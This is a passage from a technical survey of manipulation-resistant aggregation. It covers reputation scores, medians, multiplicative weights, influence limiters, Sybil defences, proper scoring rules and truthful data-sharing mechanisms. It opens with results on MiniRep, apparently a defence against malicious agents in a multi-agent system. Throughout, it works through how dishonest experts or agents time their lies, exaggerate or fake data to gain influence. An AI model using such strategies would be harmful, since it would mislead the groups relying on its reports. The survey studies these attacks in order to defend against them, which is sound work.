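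MiniRep coped with some unfamiliar attacks. Zhang and colleagues trained its checking models on five of the seven attacks and left out the two that introduce small errors. MiniRep's accuracy on MATH was 61.0% and 62.4% under these two, compared with 62.1% under the other five. Its advantage may be smaller in practice, though, because MiniRep can flag at most 30% of the agents in each task, the same share that was malicious in the tests. If five of the ten agents attacked, it could flag only three.

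The experiments were also short. Zhang and colleagues' traitors had only 30 tasks to build a record, and each run ended after 100. A plain Beta score falls more slowly when an agent has a longer good record, so an agent that had worked honestly for a year could do far more damage than the traitors did in these tests. A longer deployment would also give attackers time to learn which answers the system blocks and how soon their reputations recover.

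## Limiting the damage any one participant can do

An agent with a long good record can do a lot of harm before its reputation falls, and the group can't know in advance which agents will do this. But the group can still limit how far any one agent moves the result. Some limits require no record, while others let an agent's influence grow only as its reports prove useful.

### Medians and trimmed means

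Suppose A measures exactly 10 but adds 3, so that A, B and C report 13, 10.5 and 9.5. The reputation weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 give a fused estimate of 12, and equal weights give 11. The *median*, or middle report, is 10.5.

If A reports 1,000 instead, the reputation-weighted average jumps to 670 and the plain average to 340, but the median stays at 10.5. A's report moves the median one for one between 9.5 and 10.5, and has no further effect outside that range. In a group of any size, the median stays within the range of the honest reports as long as fewer than half of the reports are false. (If agents hear only some of the others, the connectivity limit described earlier applies too.)

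The table shows the mean squared error over many rounds if the honest errors are independent and follow bell curves with variances of 1, 4 and 4.

| Amount A adds to its report | Reputation weights | Equal weights | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 4.67 | 2.00 | 2.98 |
| 10 | 45.1 | 12.1 | 4.00 |
| 30 | 401 | 101 | 4.00 |

When everyone is honest, the median of all three reports is less accurate than A's report alone, which has a variance of 1. The median was unusually accurate in the round above. If A adds 3 to its report, equal weights do better on average, because the median is then often the higher of the other two noisy reports. The median beats equal weights only if A adds more than about 5, but its mean squared error never exceeds 4, however large the lie.

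In a large group of equally accurate agents, the median's variance is 57% higher than that of the plain average. A *trimmed mean* drops the same number of reports from the top and the bottom and averages the rest. With a tenth dropped at each end, its variance is only 6% higher than that of the plain average.

Suppose seven agents report 9.2, 9.6, 9.9, 10.1, 10.3, 10.8 and 1,000. The plain average is 151, but dropping one report from each end gives 10.14. If the agent that reported 10.8 also switches to 1,000, trimming removes only one of the two false reports and the average rises to 208. The group must therefore drop at least as many reports from each end as there are liars.

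Neither method uses reputations, and they are hard to add to a median. A *weighted median* sorts the reports and picks the one at which the running total of the weights passes one half. With a weight of 2/3, A always decides the result, so the weighted median is 13, which is worse than the weighted average. If the group caps every weight below one half, any two peers outweigh the third and the result is the ordinary median. With three peers, reputations therefore either give one agent complete control or have no effect. Larger groups allow results between these extremes.

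Medians and trimmed means also treat each name as a separate participant, so an agent that controls ten of twelve names controls both. If B and C share an error, the median has that error too, even when A is right.

### Multiplicative weights

If the group learns the true answers, it can weight agents by their track records and still have a guarantee that holds whatever most of them do. The standard method, *multiplicative weights*, comes from online learning, where researchers call the agents *experts* regardless of how much they know.

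In the version that Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, describe, each of $n$ experts reports a probability that some event will happen. The group takes the weighted average of these probabilities. Once the outcome is known, each expert's loss $\ell$ is the distance between its report and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every expert starts with a weight of 1, and after each round

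$$\text{new weight} = \text{old weight} \times (1-\eta\,\ell)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is at most one half. If $\eta = 0.1$, an expert that gave a probability of 0.8 to an event that did not happen loses 8% of its weight. Yu and Singh's rule for discounting dishonest witnesses works the same way, with a learning rate of one half.

The group's *regret* is its total loss minus that of the best single expert, which one can identify only in hindsight. If $M$ is the group's total loss and $m_i$ is expert $i$'s, then for every expert

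$$M \le (1+\eta)\,m_i + \frac{\ln n}{\eta}$$

The proof follows the total weight $W$, which starts at $n$. If the group's loss in a round is $L$, the update multiplies $W$ by $1-\eta L$, which is at most $e^{-\eta L}$. After the last round, $W$ is therefore at most $n e^{-\eta M}$. But $W$ is also at least as large as the weight of any one expert, and expert $i$'s weight is at least $(1-\eta)^{m_i}$. Putting the two together gives

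$$(1-\eta)^{m_i} \le n\,e^{-\eta M}$$

The bound follows on taking logarithms, because $-\ln(1-\eta)$ is at most $\eta + \eta^2$ for learning rates up to one half.

The bound holds however the other experts choose their reports, even if they all collude and know everyone's weights. Suppose the best expert has a total loss of 100 over 1,000 rounds. With a well-chosen learning rate, the group's loss is at most about 130 with ten experts, 153 with 1,000 and 174 with a million, even if all the additional experts lie.

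The group can further reduce the effect of extra names by giving them small starting weights. *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017) gives a form of the bound in which $\ln n$ becomes the logarithm of one over the expert's starting share. Suppose ten established agents divide 99% of the starting weight equally and a million newcomers divide the other 1% equally. The logarithm is then 2.3 for each established agent, almost the same as without the newcomers. For each newcomer it is 18.4, so the group takes much longer to benefit from a newcomer that is better than everyone else.

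The guarantee requires outcome feedback and is only as good as the best expert. If every expert loses at least 400 in 1,000 rounds, the bound is above 400 too. A group can guard against this by including a trusted source of its own among the experts, so that it can never do much worse than that source.

Regret is measured against the best single expert, but the best mix of experts can be much more accurate, as it was for A, B and C. Total regret can also be small despite a large loss in the round that matters most. Roughgarden and Schrijvers note that the standard guarantee concerns what the experts report, which may differ from what they believe if they misreport to gain weight.

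If a group must answer yes or no and always follows the side with more weight, both terms of the bound double, because the group can be completely wrong in a round when almost half of the weight was on the right answer. If it instead answers yes with probability equal to the weighted average, the original bound holds for its expected loss.

### An attacker that watches its own weight

With a fixed learning rate, the bound allows an extra loss of $\eta m_i$, which grows with each mistake the best expert makes. *Malicious Experts versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) showed that an attacker can exploit this.

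In one model, a group combines yes-or-no predictions from two experts. The honest one is right with probability $\mu$. The malicious one always knows the true answer and can choose to lie. After each round, if an expert was wrong, the group multiplies that expert's weight by a fixed number $\varepsilon$, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

If the malicious expert always lies, its weight soon becomes negligible and the group's average loss approaches $1-\mu$, the same as with the honest expert alone. Earlier work had shown that an attacker can't raise the long-run average above this if it decides in advance when to lie. It can, however, if it chooses when to lie based on its current weight.

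Suppose $\mu = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and both experts start with a weight of 1/2. The malicious expert lies whenever its weight is 1/2. If the honest expert is right in that round, the malicious expert's weight drops to 1/3. It then tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which brings its weight back to 1/2, and lies again. In the long run, the group's average loss per round is

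$$1-\mu+\mu(1-\mu)\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac13\right) = 0.115$$

instead of 0.1. The malicious expert lies in only a tenth of all rounds, so it is right as often as the honest one, and a score based only on the number of right answers would rate them equally. Other strategies might do more harm, but Bayraktar and colleagues proved that none can raise the long-run average above $1-\mu^2$, which is 0.19 here.

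Reducing the learning rate over time solves the problem. With a rate of $\sqrt{8\ln 2/t}$ in round $t$, the group's loss over $N$ rounds exceeds the honest expert's by at most about $1.18\sqrt{N} + 0.3$, whatever the malicious expert does. Over 10,000 rounds that is at most about 118, while the simple strategy above adds about 150 to the loss of a group with a fixed rate. The average extra loss per round shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows.

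The drawback is that the weights react more slowly over time. By round 10,000, a wrong answer costs an expert only about 2% of its weight. If the honest expert's instrument breaks then, the group will take a long time to notice. A forgetting factor has the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

### Influence that raters have to earn

Regret combines the loss from believing false reports with the loss from ignoring good ones. In *The influence limiter*, Resnick and Sami (2007) treated the two separately. They put a strict limit on the damage from false reports, then measured how much good information that limit wastes.

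*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, by Resnick and Sami, examines systems that use other people's ratings to recommend items such as films or news stories to a user. Ratings of an item arrive one after another, and each can change the prediction of whether the user will like it. When the user later rates the item, the algorithm checks whether each earlier rating moved the prediction towards or away from the user's verdict.

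Each rater starts with a small credit, $c/n$. The credit rises by the amount that the rater's influence reduces the prediction error and falls by the amount that it increases the error. On the next item, the algorithm limits the rater's influence so that the most harm it could do doesn't exceed the rater's credit.

One simple way to do this is to move the prediction toward the rater's value by a fraction equal to the rater's credit. Suppose the prediction is a probability of 0.5 and a rater with a credit of 0.1 says 0.8. The algorithm raises the prediction to 0.53. If the user likes the item, the error falls by 0.03 and the rater's credit rises to 0.13. If the user dislikes it, the credit falls to 0.07.

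Since credit can't become negative, the harm a rater does can exceed the good it does by at most $c/n$. An attacker with $n$ identities can therefore do net damage of at most $c$ across all items, however many honest raters there are. If $c = 1$, that limit equals the damage from turning one perfect prediction into a completely wrong one.

This protection also makes the algorithm ignore most of what honest newcomers say at first. Suppose a rater always asks for a change of 0.3, as in the example, and is right 80% of the time. Its credit then grows by about 15% per item. With $c = 1$, tolerating 100 identities means starting each rater at a credit of 0.01, which takes about 33 items to grow to 1. Tolerating 10,000 identities means starting at 0.0001, which only doubles the wait to about 66 items.

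Resnick and Sami proved a general version of this result. The algorithm discards a total amount of information of at most order $\log(n/c)$ from an honest rater, however many items the person rates. By contrast, a cap that never rose would keep discarding information from good raters indefinitely.

The method also gives little credit for copying. If B has already moved the prediction all the way to its own value, C can't improve it by repeating what B said.

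But the limit applies only to net damage, so a rater that has reduced prediction errors by a total of 5 can later increase them by 5, and can do so on the items where errors matter most. That may be acceptable for film recommendations, but vehicles would also need a limit on the harm from any single report.

### Why unlimited identities make every record worthless

In *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* (2008), Resnick and Sami proved that any algorithm with the same protection must, in the worst case, discard information of order $\log(n/c)$ from each honest rater, so the logarithmic loss is not a weakness specific to this algorithm.

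The proof uses attackers that rate items at random. Suppose 1,000 fake raters guess whether a user will like each item, with an even chance of being right. On average, about one of them gets the first ten items right. If the algorithm gave full influence to anyone with ten right answers in a row, it would probably give it to one of these fake raters. With a million fake raters, it would have to require about 20 right answers in a row.

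If the number of identities is unlimited, some guesser will match the user's verdicts, however long the record. To be safe, the algorithm would have to trust no one and discard everything honest raters report. Unlike the Sybil results for networks of peers that rate one another, this result holds even though the algorithm checks every rater against the user's own verdicts. A deposit or another barrier to new identities therefore also lets honest newcomers gain influence sooner.

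In *DSybil*, Yu, Shi and colleagues limit the number of fake votes on each item instead of the total number of fake identities. Their system is for users who regularly choose among good and bad items, such as news stories. A user chooses at most on the order of $D\log M$ bad items. Here $M$ is the largest number of fake votes on any one item, and $D$ is the smallest number of honest voters who together have voted for a large share of the good items, such as 60%. Yu and colleagues proved that no method can achieve a lower order of growth. $D$ tends to be small because a few enthusiasts cast a large share of the votes.

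An attacker might try to gain trust with little effort by voting for items that are already popular. DSybil counters this by checking whether the voters a user already trusts provide enough help with the current choice. If they do, nobody gains trust by voting for the same item.

Yu and colleagues tested DSybil on a year of data from Digg, a site where users voted for news stories. With up to 10 billion fake votes and an average of 1,239 honest voters per story, about 12% of the recommendations were bad. The figure dropped to about 4% for users who had used DSybil for a month before the attack began. To limit $M$, DSybil can require every voting identity to solve a one-minute computing puzzle each week once an item has too many votes. Casting 10 billion votes would then take about a million computers.

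### Damage that comes later

The Influence Limiter measures only the immediate effect of a rating, but a rating can also affect later predictions. Many recommender systems use ratings to work out which items are similar. An attacker could give two unrelated films similar ratings, which might hardly change the predictions for either film but still lead the system to treat them as similar. When honest users later praise one film, the system would also recommend the other, and those users could lose credit for the resulting mistakes.

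Resnick and Sami acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover such attacks. They compare the attacks to trades in a prediction market that mislead other traders so that the manipulator can profit from their mistakes later. They consider the danger greater in recommender systems because the algorithms are often well known, so attackers can work out in advance how a rating will affect later predictions.

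The same problem arises when agents average repeatedly. Limiting a participant's immediate effect in each round would only delay a bot that never changes its value.

### Protecting every honest group at once

Medians, multiplicative weights and the Influence Limiter all use repeated reports from the same agents. Paul Christiano designed the protocol in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* for large online communities, where two people may deal with each other only once.

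The community has $N$ users. In each round, two of them get an opportunity to interact, and each decides whether to accept. If either declines, both receive nothing. If they interact, each receives a payoff between $-\rho$ and $\rho$ and learns only its own.

For example, Alice can give up 1 unit of payoff to do Bob a favour worth slightly more than 1 unit to him on average. Luck determines whether he gets nothing or a fairly large benefit. If Bob says he received nothing, he may have been unlucky, Alice may only have pretended to help, or Bob may be lying. A single interaction therefore reveals very little about either of them.

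To state the guarantee, choose any group $H$ whose members follow the protocol. Its benchmark is the total payoff its members would have received if they had known one another from the start, accepted every opportunity to interact within the group and refused everyone else. Over $T$ rounds, the protocol's expected payoff for the group falls short of this benchmark by at most the order of

$$\rho\,\sqrt[3]{N T^2}$$

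This holds for every such group at the same time, so nobody has to identify the honest users. It also allows for differences in taste. People who like horror films and people who like comedies can each form a group with its own benchmark, although neither group's recommendations suit the other. The published version of *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* emphasises that the protocol works even if a large majority of users are malicious. The honest users then divide the loss among fewer people.

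The guarantee requires either that users can pay one another, that only one side has anything at stake (as when a user chooses a film), or that honest partners expect equal payoffs on average.

### How the planner learns whom to connect

A central planner keeps a table with a number $P_{ab}$ for every pair of users, which is the probability that $a$ and $b$ should accept an opportunity to interact. All these probabilities start at 1. After each round, a learning algorithm proposes how strongly to *cut* each pair ($C_{ab}$) and how strongly to *join* it ($J_{ab}$), and the planner updates the table:

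$$\text{new } P_{ab} = P_{ab} - C_{ab}\,P_{ab} + J_{ab}\,(1-P_{ab})$$

If a pair has a probability of 0.8, a cut of 0.1 and a join of 0.02, its new probability is 0.8 − 0.08 + 0.004 = 0.724. If the cut and join stayed the same, the probability would eventually settle at 0.02/0.12, or about 0.17.

The learning algorithm, much like multiplicative weights, has low regret, meaning that its adjustments do almost as well as the best fixed set of adjustments chosen in hindsight. It follows that no honest group can do much worse than its benchmark. If one did, joining all its members to one another and cutting them off from outsiders would be a fixed set of adjustments that brought a large improvement, so the algorithm would have high regret.

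Favours need one more step, because the person doing the favour always loses by it at first. The protocol gives every user a balance, which rises when they help others and falls when they receive help. The planner then learns from an average of the two users' payoffs, weighted by their balances. If Alice and Bob have equal balances, a favour that lowers her payoff by 1 and raises his by 1.2 counts as a gain of 0.1. If Alice's balance is 1.5 and Bob's is 0.5, the same favour counts as a loss of 0.45. The planner therefore learns to cut off users who keep taking more than they give.

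### What each dishonest user costs

With $k$ rounds per user ($T = kN$), the bound on the loss becomes $\rho N k^{2/3}$. Each additional dishonest user therefore adds a loss of order $\rho k^{2/3}$, regardless of the community's size. The loss per round shrinks as $k$ grows, because $k^{2/3}$ grows more slowly than $k$.

Christiano also proved that no protocol can guarantee a loss below the order of $\rho k^{1/2}$ per user. If all payoffs were random coin tosses, nobody could predict a good partner, yet some group would have been lucky in hindsight, and no protocol could guarantee matching that group's benchmark.

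Ignoring constants, $k^{2/3}$ is 100 and $k^{1/2}$ is about 32 when $k$ is 1,000. To halve the loss per round, the protocol needs eight times as many rounds, while one that reached the lower bound would need four times as many. The gap arises because the proof requires the planner to change its table slowly. Christiano thought the better rate was probably achievable. Combining that rate with counting only interactions that involve an honest user might cut the interactions each user needs from tens of thousands to hundreds.

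The 2017 thesis *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* reaches the better rate for related problems, such as choosing which merchants to recommend to users who report back on their experience. In the simplest case, each user's extra loss after $k$ decisions is about $\sqrt{k\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the share of manipulative users. If the system knows how users are connected, for example from a social network, $\alpha$ can instead be the share of honest users' connections that lead to manipulative ones. If 30% of users are manipulative but only 1% of honest users' connections lead to them, the bound for 100 decisions drops from about 5.5 to 1, again ignoring constants.

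Christiano acknowledges several practical limits of the original protocol. It is not distributed, because a central planner has to solve a large optimisation problem covering all the users. It assumes that interactions happen one at a time. It is not incentive-compatible, since users can gain by reporting a lower payoff than they received. It is also not Sybil-proof, because it limits the damage per identity, so an attacker with a hundred identities can do up to a hundred times as much. Christiano suggests that users could pay a deposit large enough to cover any damage they might do.

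### Choosing partners and fusing estimates

Choosing whom to interact with is a different problem from fusing estimates, because a bad partner harms only the user who accepts the interaction, while a false report can mislead everyone who relies on the fused estimate in the same round.

An interaction also either happens or doesn't, whereas a fused estimate can give a noisy report a small weight. B's error variance of 4 makes it four times as noisy as A, but its report should still get a weight of 1/6. If the planner had to decide whether A should listen to B, it could control how often A listened but not how much weight B's report received.

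The largest difference is that the payoffs of separate interactions add up, whereas the value of a report depends on the other reports. If C repeats B, either report is useful alone, but both together are no better than one. A designer could treat "A uses B's report" as an interaction and count the reduction in A's error as the payoff, but this would require outcome feedback and would count the same information twice when C copied B. Christiano's guarantee therefore does not directly apply to fused estimates. The protocol is better suited to deciding which peers an agent should deal with, and the agent would still need another method to weight their reports.

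## Making honest reports the best strategy

Limits on influence reduce the harm from a false report, whatever the motive. When an agent lies to gain something, the group can also try to make honesty more rewarding than lying. Sometimes the weighting rule gives agents a reason to lie, because an agent that wants more weight will send whatever report the rule rewards.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers give the example of FiveThirtyEight, a website that publicly rated pollsters and combined their election polls. A low rating could cost a pollster future business, so pollsters had a reason to consider the rating formula as well as voters' opinions.

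### Scores that reward exaggeration

Suppose an expert believes that rain is 70% likely. The group uses the multiplicative weights described earlier, with the absolute error (the distance between report and outcome) as the loss. If the expert reports a probability $r$, it expects an error of

$$0.7\,(1-r) + 0.3\,r = 0.7 - 0.4\,r$$

This falls as $r$ rises, so the expert does best to report 100%. It then expects an error of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for the honest report. With squared error, the expected loss is

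$$0.7\,(1-r)^2 + 0.3\,r^2 = (r-0.7)^2 + 0.21$$

and the best report is 70%.

A loss function is *proper* if experts minimise their expected loss by reporting what they believe, whatever that is. It is *strictly proper* if every other report gives a higher expected loss. Squared error is strictly proper, but absolute error is not even proper. When higher scores are better, the usual term is *proper scoring rule*.

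When experts exaggerate, the group loses information it needs. In an example from Roughgarden and Schrijvers, one expert puts the probability of an event at 49% and another at 100%, so their average belief is 74.5%. If experts are scored by absolute error, the first expert reports 0%, so the average report is 50% and the group sees a tie.

Switching to squared error does not always solve the problem. If a group has to answer yes or no, and answers yes with probability $q$, its chance of being wrong is the absolute error of $q$. It can still score the experts with a proper rule, but the scores then don't measure the error it wants to minimise. Roughgarden and Schrijvers proved that this mismatch weakens the guarantee a group can get. If the group always follows the side with more weight, the best truthful rule they found guarantees a long-run loss of at most 3.41 times the best expert's, compared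 with about twice if the experts are honest. If the experts want weight, the ordinary rule's loss can be four or more times the best expert's.

### When experts want a larger share

With squared error, ordinary multiplicative weights make honesty the best choice for an expert that wants to maximise its own weight. But an expert's influence depends on its share of the total weight, so doubling every weight would change nobody's influence. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) therefore assumes that experts maximise their share, and shows that squared error then no longer guarantees that honesty is the best choice.

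Suppose ten experts have equal weights and the learning rate is 0.5. Nine of them report that rain is impossible, and the tenth believes it is 50% likely. If it rains, the nine lose half their weight, so the same weight for the tenth expert is a larger share of the total than on a dry day. The tenth expert therefore gains by reporting a higher chance of rain than it believes. Its best report is about 62%, which raises its expected share of the total weight from 12.57% to 12.66%. With a learning rate of 0.1, the total weight changes less and the best report is about 52%.

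Freeman and colleagues remove this motive by updating the shares directly:

$$\text{new share}_i = \text{old share}_i \times \bigl(1 - \eta\,(\ell_i - \bar\ell)\bigr)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is expert $i$'s squared error (or another proper loss between 0 and 1), and $\bar\ell$ is the experts' average loss, weighted by their shares. Suppose A, B and C have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The average loss is 0.23, and with $\eta = 0.5$ the new shares are 0.533, 0.305 and 0.163. They add up to one (apart from rounding) without rescaling.

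To see why honesty is now best, write $\pi_i$ for the old share and separate the expert's own loss from everyone else's:

$$\text{new share}_i = \pi_i - \eta\,\pi_i(1-\pi_i)\,\ell_i + \eta\,\pi_i\sum_{j\ne i}\pi_j\ell_j$$

The expert cannot affect the last term. The factor multiplying its own loss is the same whether it rains or not, so the expert maximises its expected share by minimising its expected loss. Because the loss is proper, it does this by reporting its belief.

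The rule comes from *wagering mechanisms*, in which people bet on their own forecasts. In Lambert and colleagues' 2008 scheme, people with below-average forecasting losses win money from those with above-average losses, and the total amount of money stays the same. Freeman and colleagues treat each expert's share as its money. If experts bet their whole share in every round, one bad forecast could take most of it. An expert with a share of 0.1 and a loss of 1 would drop to 0.01 if nobody else had any loss. The rule therefore makes each expert bet only a fraction $\eta$ of its share. With $\eta = 0.1$, the same expert would keep 0.091.

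The bound on regret follows from the fact that no share can exceed one. The best of $K$ experts starts with $1/K$, so over $T$ rounds its share can grow by a factor of at most $K$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \eta\,T$$

which is $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$ for the best choice of $\eta$. With ten experts, this is 96 over 1,000 rounds and 304 over 10,000, so the average extra loss per round falls from 0.096 to 0.030. Since honesty is each expert's best strategy, the group can expect to do almost as well as the expert with the best beliefs, even though it sees only reports.

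Ensuring truthfulness does not worsen the order of the regret bound for proper losses in general, but it does for squared error, where a well-tuned method with honest experts can keep regret at the order of $\ln K$ however many rounds there are. Freeman and colleagues tested their rule on forecasts from a FiveThirtyEight prediction contest and found almost the same regret as with multiplicative weights.

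### Hearing one expert at a time

Sometimes a group can afford only one report per round. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, describe an agency that pays a single forecaster to research each question. The other forecasters do no research and send no report, so the agency cannot compare their losses.

The usual remedy is to choose each expert with a known probability and divide its loss by that probability. If the agency chooses an expert 10% of the time, a loss of 0.6 counts as 6, and the estimates are right on average. But losses this large could make a share negative. Freeman and colleagues prevented this by choosing some experts completely at random, and their bound on regret rose to the order of $T^{2/3}(K\ln K)^{1/3}$.

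Mortazavi and colleagues proved that this method's worst-case regret grows at least as fast as $T^{2/3}$, whatever its settings. The same year, Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, showed that lower regret is possible with a small correction to the estimated losses, which reduces it to the order of $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$. Over a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000.

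Zimmert and Marinov also found a method that doesn't need the large estimates. It subtracts $\eta\pi\ell$ from the chosen expert's share, where $\pi$ is that share and $\ell$ is the expert's loss, and divides the amount among all the experts in proportion to the squares of their shares. The squares make the rule fair, because an expert with share $\pi$ is chosen with probability $\pi$, so this deduction averages $\eta\pi^2\ell$, and the expert gets the same amount back on average if all the experts are equally accurate.

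### Experts that plan ahead

All of these rules assume that an expert cares only about its share in the next round. An expert that hopes for a prize after the last round cares about its final share instead. Its share after this round determines how much it can win or lose in the next, so its final share is not a linear function of this round's loss, and it may gain by misreporting.

Freeman and colleagues proposed a method for such experts that worked well in simulations, but they had no proof that its regret stays low. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, gave the first method with proofs of both truthfulness and low regret. It uses lotteries. Before each new round, the group holds a lottery for every past round. It draws one of the $K$ experts at random, and that expert receives a penalty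 point with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\,\ell$$

where $\ell$ is its loss in the past round. Nobody else can receive a point in that lottery. The group then follows the expert with the fewest points and breaks ties at random. With ten experts, a loss of 0.2 means a 5.5% chance of a point, and a loss of 0.6 means 6.5%.

An expert's report changes only its own chance of receiving a point in that round's lotteries. A point never helps the expert, and the chance of receiving one rises linearly with a proper loss, so the expert does best to report its belief, whichever future round it cares about. Each lottery also draws only one expert, so in any lottery where the expert's own report counts, the outcome cannot affect a rival's points.

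The table compares how regret grows under each method, leaving out constants.

| What the expert wants | Reports per round | Regret | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger share next round | All | $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ | Freeman and colleagues |
| A larger share next round | One | $T^{2/3}(K\ln K)^{1/3}$ | Freeman and colleagues |
| A larger share next round | One | $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$ | Zimmert and Marinov |
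| To be chosen in any future rounds | All | $\sqrt{KT}\,\ln T$ | Komiyama and colleagues |
| To be chosen in any future rounds | One | $T^{2/3}K^{1/3}\ln T$ | Komiyama and colleagues |

The lotteries make regret depend much more on the number of experts, $K$. With a million experts, $\sqrt{\ln K}$ is only 3.7 but $\sqrt{K}$ is 1,000, so the method loses most of the protection that multiplicative weights give against many useless or fake experts. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that every truthful method for experts who plan ahead has this weakness, but they have not proved it.

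Their guarantee also requires experts to believe that the rounds are independent. Forecasts for neighbouring states in the same election would break this condition, because an expert that is wrong about one state is probably also wrong about its neighbours.

A group may not need its members to be exactly truthful. Mortazavi and colleagues note that Hedge, a close relative of multiplicative weights, is approximately truthful, and that this is enough for good results under some assumptions. The example with ten experts also suggests this, since the distortion is small at a learning rate of 0.1.

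### Sharing data without free riders

Agents that pool measurements usually care more about getting an accurate estimate for themselves than about how much weight their reports receive, so they are tempted to let others do the measuring. *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) studies agents that pay for each measurement of the same quantity and try to minimise their squared error plus their costs.

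Suppose each measurement has an error variance of 100 and costs 0.01, and each agent wants to minimise the sum of its estimate's error variance and its measurement costs. An agent working alone does best with 100 measurements, which give an error variance of 1 and a cost of 1, for a total of 2. If 25 agents take 20 measurements each and pool all 500, each has an error variance of 0.2 and a cost of 0.2, for a total of 0.4. But an agent that takes none and uses the other agents' 480 has an error variance of 0.208 and no cost. If all the agents reason like this, the group takes only about 100 measurements altogether, and the average total per agent is 1.04 instead of 0.4.

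Requiring 20 measurements from everyone does not help, because an agent can invent 20 numbers, receive the pool and leave its own inventions out of its estimate. Chen and colleagues respond by reducing the quality of what such an agent receives. Their mechanism sets aside 20 of the other agents' measurements at random and compares their average with the average of the agent's submission. It returns those 20 unchanged, but adds random noise to each of the remaining 460. The standard deviation of the noise is proportional to the difference between the two averages:

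$$\text{noise variance} = \alpha^2 \times (\text{difference})^2$$

In this example, $\alpha^2$ is at least 20. Suppose the true value is 50 and an agent submits 20 invented numbers that average 0. The difference is about 50, so the noise variance is at least 50,000, and the 460 noisy measurements together carry less information than one clean measurement. The agent ends up with an error of about 4.8, more than twice its total of 2 from working alone.

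A more careful cheat could take five real measurements and generate 20 numbers around their average. This makes the submission larger, but its average is still no more accurate than that of five measurements. The expected squared difference is 100/5 + 100/20 = 25, compared with 10 for an honest agent, so the cheat receives noise with 2.5 times the variance.

Honest agents receive some noise too, since two honest averages differ by chance. Chen and colleagues proved that the total for all the agents is still at most twice the minimum, which is 0.8 per agent here. Agents learn from the mechanism how much noise it added, and they combine the clean and noisy data with inverse-variance weights. The proof depends on these weights, because if the designers had assumed plain averages, an agent could have gained accuracy by switching to better weights and then taken fewer measurements.

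Honesty is a *Nash equilibrium* of this mechanism, meaning that no agent gains by changing its strategy while the others stay honest. There are other equilibria. If all the agents add 7 to their data and subtract 7 from their final estimates, they do just as well, but anyone else who uses the shared data gets an answer that is 7 too high.

### When measuring costs some agents more

When agents have different costs, the total cost of collecting data is lowest if the agent with the lowest cost collects it all. That agent may then be better off working alone. If it serves a group of 25, the sum of its error and costs is 2.6 times what it would be alone. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a different benchmark, the lowest group total of error and costs that leaves no agent worse off than working alone.

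Their mechanism also compares each agent's data with the others' and adds noise. The comparison needs enough data from other agents, but an efficient division of labour leaves too little, so agents with high costs sometimes have to take extra measurements. If costs are similar, the total is at most eight times the benchmark, but in the worst case the guarantee is only a factor of $\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ agents.

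Clinton and colleagues also proved three limits on what any mechanism can do:

- If honesty is an agent's best strategy whatever the others do, every agent's error and costs add up to at least half of what they would be alone.
- The same holds if following the rules never leaves an agent worse off than working alone, whatever the others do.
- For some sets of unequal costs, the total in every Nash equilibrium of every mechanism is of order $\sqrt{m}$ times the benchmark.

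Only the result about $\sqrt{m}$ depends on unequal costs. In the example with 25 equal agents, a mechanism with either of the stronger guarantees would leave each agent with a total of at least 1, whereas the mechanism of Chen and colleagues achieves 0.8 or less. Adding more agents would widen the gap. A group that wants most of the benefit of pooling therefore has to accept a guarantee that holds only if the other agents follow the rules.

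### Rewards that are both truthful and fair

A group may also want to pay its members according to what they contribute. Paying for quantity invites duplicates, and many methods that divide rewards fairly take the submitted data at face value. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, combine fair payment with a motive for honesty. A trusted mediator keeps a secret set of test data $S$ and values a dataset $D$ by how much more probable it makes that set:

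$$v(D) = \ln P(S \mid D) - \ln P(S)$$

For a single test case, this is a proper scoring rule. Suppose the test is whether it rains, and an honest dataset raises the predicted chance of rain from 50% to 80%. The dataset scores 0.47 if it rains and −0.92 if it stays dry, an average of 0.19. If the owner submits several copies and pushes the prediction to 95%, the score becomes 0.64 if it rains and −2.30 if it stays dry. Since the true chance is still 80%, the average drops to 0.05.

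The mediator then pays each owner its Shapley value, which compares the value of subgroups with and without the owner's data. Owners who add nothing get nothing, and those who contribute equally get equal pay. An owner cannot change the value of subgroups that exclude its data. If the others are honest, it maximises the value of every subgroup that includes its data by being honest too, so Shapley payments preserve its incentive to be honest.

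The test data must stay secret, because an owner that knew them could drop whatever did not match. A limited budget causes a problem similar to the one with shares of weight. If the mediator divides all the payments by the largest one, the divisor depends on what each owner submits, and the proof fails. Sim and colleagues recommend fixing the scale in advance and capping the payments. An owner still cannot gain by lying, but if its payment would otherwise exceed the cap, lying may not reduce what it receives.

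They tested the method on four datasets, mostly with three owners. One owner either told the truth or tried one of five tricks, such as submitting half its data, adding noise or sending three copies. That owner earned the most on average by telling the truth when the test data fitted the assumed model. After they added a lot of noise to the test data, the owner earned more from some tricks than from telling the truth, because the dishonest datasets led to less confident predictions. The method also assumes that nobody submits several datasets under different names.

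### Paying for information with access

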